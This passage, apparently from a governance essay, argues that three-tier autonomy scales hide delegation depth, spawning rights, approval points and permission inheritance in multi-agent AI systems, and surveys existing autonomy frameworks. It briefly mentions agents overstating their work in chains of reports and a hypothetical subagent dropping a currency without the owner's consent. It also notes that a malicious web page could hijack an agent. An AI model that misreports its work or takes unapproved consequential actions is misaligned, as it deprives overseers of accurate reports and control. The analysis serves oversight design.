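| Lead needed | Chance that all 243 primitive tasks succeed | Average attempts per task |
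|---|---|---|
| 1 (the first answer wins) | 9% | 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 99.97% | 3.1 |

Voting makes the larger system more reliable than the smaller one is without it, at about three times the cost. The 9% figure is therefore a poor argument against deep trees in general.

Voting has its own assumption that agents' errors are independent. Shared weaknesses do harm here, because a wrong answer that most agents agree on wins the vote. In an early test, Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 moves twice and found none that went wrong both times. But in the full run, when they repaired badly formatted answers and counted them, the first two votes were both wrong on the same move more often than independence would predict. Discarding those answers reduced the problem, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

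A more basic limit is that voting on a primitive task can't repair the instruction. If a garbled message asks for the wrong thing, all the voters will do the wrong thing and agree. The Hanoi system avoided this because the researchers gave every agent the strategy directly. The agents passed one another only a short list of disk positions, which the program could compare exactly, so more than a million handoffs went through without a loss. An instruction like "Rebuild the checkout" has no single correct wording, so a program can't compare two versions of it in the same way.

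Agents can also vote on how to split a task. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues had some agents propose ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and others vote on the proposals. With the splitting depth fixed at 5 and enough votes at each step, the system solved all its problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Arithmetic is a favourable case because every sub-problem has one right answer. Still, the experiment suggests that a system's reliability depends at least as much on how it checks its work as on its depth, and the three labels contain no information about either.

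### Five things the labels hide

A three-tier scale doesn't record how many handoffs separate an action from the last human approval. In a deep tree, that number may be large or small. If a person reviews every task at one chosen depth before the agents go any further, the handoffs for later actions are counted from that review.

| Depth of the approved tasks | Approvals needed | Handoffs from there to a primitive task |
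|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 27 | 2 |
| 4 | 81 | 1 |
| 5 | 243 | 0 |

If the user gives 27 approvals at depth 3, the larger system's actions are as close to a person's approval as the smaller system's are when the user approves only the original request. But 27 approvals are a lot of work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that people who get too many requests start to approve them without much thought, so moving approvals further down doesn't always give more control.

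Counting three tiers doesn't show which agents have the right to start new ones. In the smaller system, the user's agent and its three subagents start others. If nothing prevents the nine agents at the bottom from doing the same, the system can grow beyond its current depth of 2. Starting an agent also takes a different skill from doing the task. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may be competent at its own work but a poor judge of which other agents to trust. They propose "meta-permissions", which determine what an agent may allow its subagents to do.

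A three-tier scale doesn't show how many agents run at once. If each primitive task takes a minute, the larger system needs about four hours to do all 243 one after another. A person who spots a misunderstanding after ten minutes can stop it with 233 tasks still to go. If the agents work in parallel, they finish all the tasks within a minute, before that person notices the misunderstanding.

**A three-tier scale doesn't show where agents reinterpret the goal.** Whenever an agent splits a task, it restates someone else's instruction in its own words. This happens four times in the smaller system and 121 times in the larger one, where 120 of the 121 tasks are labelled "tactical". Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations, for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without question. If every agent in a long chain has a wide zone, a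 small misreading near the top can reach the bottom without any agent objecting. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to query ambiguous instructions, even those that break no rule.

Counting three tiers misses whether permissions narrow as agents delegate work. If each agent in the larger system gives each subagent access to a different third of its own files, an agent at the bottom can reach 1/243 of the files. If subagents inherit everything, any of the 243 can reach every file, and so can an attacker who hijacks one of them through a malicious web page. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the final agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool can confirm that the request is genuine, but not that it matches anything the user authorised.

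*Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines formal types of delegation, including one that restricts the subagent to part of what its parent may do and one that ends after a fixed number of handoffs. To enforce the first type, the software needs a way to determine which of two permissions is narrower. Reading ten rows of a table is clearly narrower than reading all of it, but emailing one customer is harder to compare with reading every customer's address. The paper leaves such rankings to experts in each domain.

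### What existing scales and measures record

Most published autonomy scales don't count tiers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes one scale based on the AI's role and another based on the user's. The objection to three tiers doesn't apply to scales like these, but they can miss depth for other reasons.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines five levels by the user's role. At Level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work. The user becomes a collaborator at Level 2, a consultant at Level 3 and an approver at Level 4, and at Level 5 is only an observer with an emergency off-switch. The level is a design decision, so a developer can set a very capable agent to Level 2 by making it work closely with its user.

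The user may be another AI agent. In one of the paper's examples, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialist agent, which makes the chatbot that agent's user. The scale therefore grades each agent's autonomy only in relation to its immediate user. In the larger example system, every subagent could collaborate closely with its parent and count as Level 2, while the agent at the top never consults the person who made the request and counts as Level 5. The system would then have 363 agents with low autonomy and one with high autonomy, although no human took part after the first message.

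Feng and colleagues also propose that independent bodies issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would run it with a standby user and increase the user's involvement until the agent did well enough. The standby user may be an AI, in which case the test wouldn't show how much help the agent needs from people. A certificate covers a particular model and set of prompts and tools, so an agent that gained a tool for starting subagents would need a new certificate. It is less clear whether a developer who raised the depth cap from 1 to 5 would have to apply again.

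In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy from A.0 to A.5, a scale adapted from J3016's automation levels. A system at A.3 does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions, and one at A.5 needs no oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't use tiers, subagents or depth to define the grades.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that hierarchical task networks (HTNs) use three levels of abstraction, which they call strategic, tactical and operational. This is a mistake, because HTN planning in general doesn't fix the number of levels. The mistake has little effect on their own scales, which don't use the three levels, but a reader could easily take it as support for a three-tier scale.

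They also grade the complexity of an agent's goals. At the third of five grades above zero, an agent breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly. At the fourth, it balances many subgoals, some of them difficult in themselves. These grades allow for nested subgoals but don't measure the nesting, so both example systems could be placed at the fourth. Their other suggestion, measuring the length of the plan, would distinguish 9 primitive tasks from 243, but it would give the larger system the same score as a single agent that did all 243 tasks from a flat list.

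Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, inspect a program's source code instead of running it. They grade its autonomy as low, middle or high on each of five attributes: the actions available to it, its environment, how its agents interact, how involved humans are and how easily people can observe it. These three grades are unrelated to the three tiers of control. Three raters tried this method on ten applications built with AutoGen, a framework for systems with several agents.

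The grade for interaction comes closest to measuring the agent tree. It separates agents that follow a fixed sequence, interact flexibly within limits, or interact without limits. But the raters looked for settings that cap the number of conversation rounds or automatic replies, and an agent can start a nested conversation within a single round. Cihon and colleagues know that subagents matter, since they mention an AutoGen feature that can create them without limit, but their code flags don't measure how deep the nesting goes.

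Their results also show how a single grade for a whole agent tree can mislead. In two of the ten applications, GraphRAG and Dream Team, one subagent involves a human and the rest work alone. Under the scoring key, a mixture of settings should get a middle grade, but GraphRAG got the lowest autonomy grade for human involvement and Dream Team the highest. The raters agreed fairly well on this attribute, so the problem is probably the use of one grade for agents that differ.

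Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies how agents behave in use. One measure is the length of a turn, which is how long Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it. Half of turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic calls duration an imperfect measure and notes that subagents shorten turns by working at the same time. This can reverse the ranking of two systems. If the larger example system ran its primitive tasks in parallel, it could finish in minutes. A single agent doing the same work would take hours and look far more autonomous.

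Anthropic analysed 998,481 separate tool calls from other companies' agents and had Claude score each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. It had no reliable way to link the calls into sessions, so nobody could reconstruct the agent trees from this data. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it published no figures on how deep the trees went. There was little to report at the time, because Claude Code's subagents couldn't start their own subagents until June 2026.

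Two recent proposals start from the tasks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) turns a record of clicks and other small actions into a hierarchy of steps. It defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex kind of task at which the agent succeeds often enough. This definition uses the hierarchy, but it measures ability more than independence, and the result depends on how the software groups the actions.

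*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) suggests recording interactions during each task at the lowest level and combining them into scores for agents, teams or whole systems. These records could preserve everything that the three tiers hide, as long as they are kept along with the combined score. If a person approved 242 of the larger system's 243 primitive tasks, the approval rate would be 99.6%, even if the one unapproved task was an email to every customer.

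Tomašev and colleagues come closest to covering depth, although they offer no scale. In their example, agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C. A may have no way to observe C, so B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A then has to check both B's own work and whether B checked C properly. An auditor could use the full set of reports to trace who delegated what to whom, and so work out each action's depth and its distance from the last approval.

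However, a signature proves who wrote a report, not that the report is true. Agents often overstate how much they have done, and a chain of signed reports could pass an exaggeration all the way up. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues therefore add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. Only the second option brings a person back into the chain. Accepting liability settles who pays if something goes wrong, which may make the agent's owner more careful, but it leaves the actions below as far from human approval as before.

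Nobody has tested the proposed framework at scale, and its authors accept that the checks would take time and money. They suggest cheaper arrangements for routine work, which would leave many agent trees without a complete record.

### The case for a short scale

A single number is easy to use. A law can require extra safeguards from Level 4 upwards, and a journalist can explain Level 4 in one sentence. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, uses the five levels of Feng and colleagues and requires stricter controls at higher levels. It cites J3016 as evidence that such a scale can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice. Few people would read a full record of 363 handoffs, so a simple scale is more useful even though it leaves out detail.

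Depth is also a poor substitute for an autonomy scale, because the depth of a task tree depends on how someone describes the task and which model carries it out. A single agent at depth 0 that runs for a week without consulting anyone is more autonomous, in any ordinary sense, than a deep tree that involves a person at every step.

A legal limit on depth would also be easy to evade, because a script could start all 243 of the larger system's bottom agents at depth 1 with the same work and permissions.

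These are good reasons not to grade autonomy by depth, but they don't justify leaving depth out of the description. Buyers and insurers want to know a car's top speed even though it is a bad measure of safety. These reasons also don't justify a scale that counts three tiers, because the user-role scale is just as short and tells people what role they have to play, which the three-tier scale does not.

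### Adding four quantities to the scale

A developer could publish a level on a short scale together with four quantities:

- the depth cap;
- the depth reached in a particular job, for both the agent tree and the task tree;
- spawning rights, meaning which agents may start others;
- the approval points, where work stops until a person agrees.

The first and third are settings that an inspector can look up before the agents start, but checking the second requires a log. Checking approval points requires both, because the settings show where the agents should stop and the log shows whether they did.

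Suppose the agent that moves the web shop to a new payment provider runs in Claude Code with the default depth cap of 3. The owner has turned off permission prompts and asked to hear from it only if it gets stuck. The lead agent emails the customers and copies the records, while one subagent rebuilds the checkout and drops support for one currency in the process.

| Description | Entry for the web shop |
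|---|---|
| Three tiers, by position | One strategic task, four tactical, three operational |
| User-role scale | Level 4: the owner is an approver |
| Depth cap | 3 |
| Depth reached | Agent tree 1, task tree 4 |
| Spawning rights | The lead agent and any subagent at depth 1 or 2 |
| Approval points | The original request only |

The three-tier entry gives the owner no specific reason to worry. Level 4 is more useful, because an owner who reads it knows to expect very few questions. The last row shows that, in practice, neither the email nor the currency decision needs the owner's consent.

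Suppose the owner now adds two approval points, one before any message to customers and one before any change to how they can pay. The agent stays at Level 4, because Feng and colleagues allow users at that level to choose in advance which actions need approval. The tiers and the depth cap also stay the same. Yet the owner now sees the email before it goes out and can save the currency. Of the four quantities, the approval points make the most difference here.

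Requiring approval for irreversible actions needn't be a great burden. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it studied were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, approvals would interrupt the work about once in 125 calls. But Claude itself classified the calls, and the data covers only one company's models and probably includes some tests, so the rate may be very different for other agents.

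Publishing approval points also doesn't mean requiring a person to approve everything. Anthropic argues against such a requirement because it would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. In its data, experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A list of approval points therefore leaves out some of the control people have over an agent.

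The depth figures are most informative when read with the settings. With a cap of 3 and approval of the original request only, no action by these agents can be more than three handoffs from something the owner approved. In this job, the email was zero handoffs away and the currency decision was one. These were the two actions the owner most needed to know about, even though both numbers look reassuring. A small distance makes a garbled instruction less likely, but the action can still be harmful.

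The depth reached should also be reported with the name of the model, because a better model can flatten the task tree without changing the owner's control. A regulator would learn very little from comparing these figures between two companies. They are more useful to an owner tracking one system over time. If the agent tree went from depth 1 to depth 3 next month with the same model and tools, the owner would have good reason to check the log.

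The four quantities still leave out how many agents run at once and whether permissions narrow when an agent delegates to a subagent. Permissions matter in the web shop because the subagent that rebuilds the checkout inherits the lead agent's access to the customer mailing list, which it doesn't need. If the description included one more line about this, the owner would know, and the developer could remove the access before the subagent starts.
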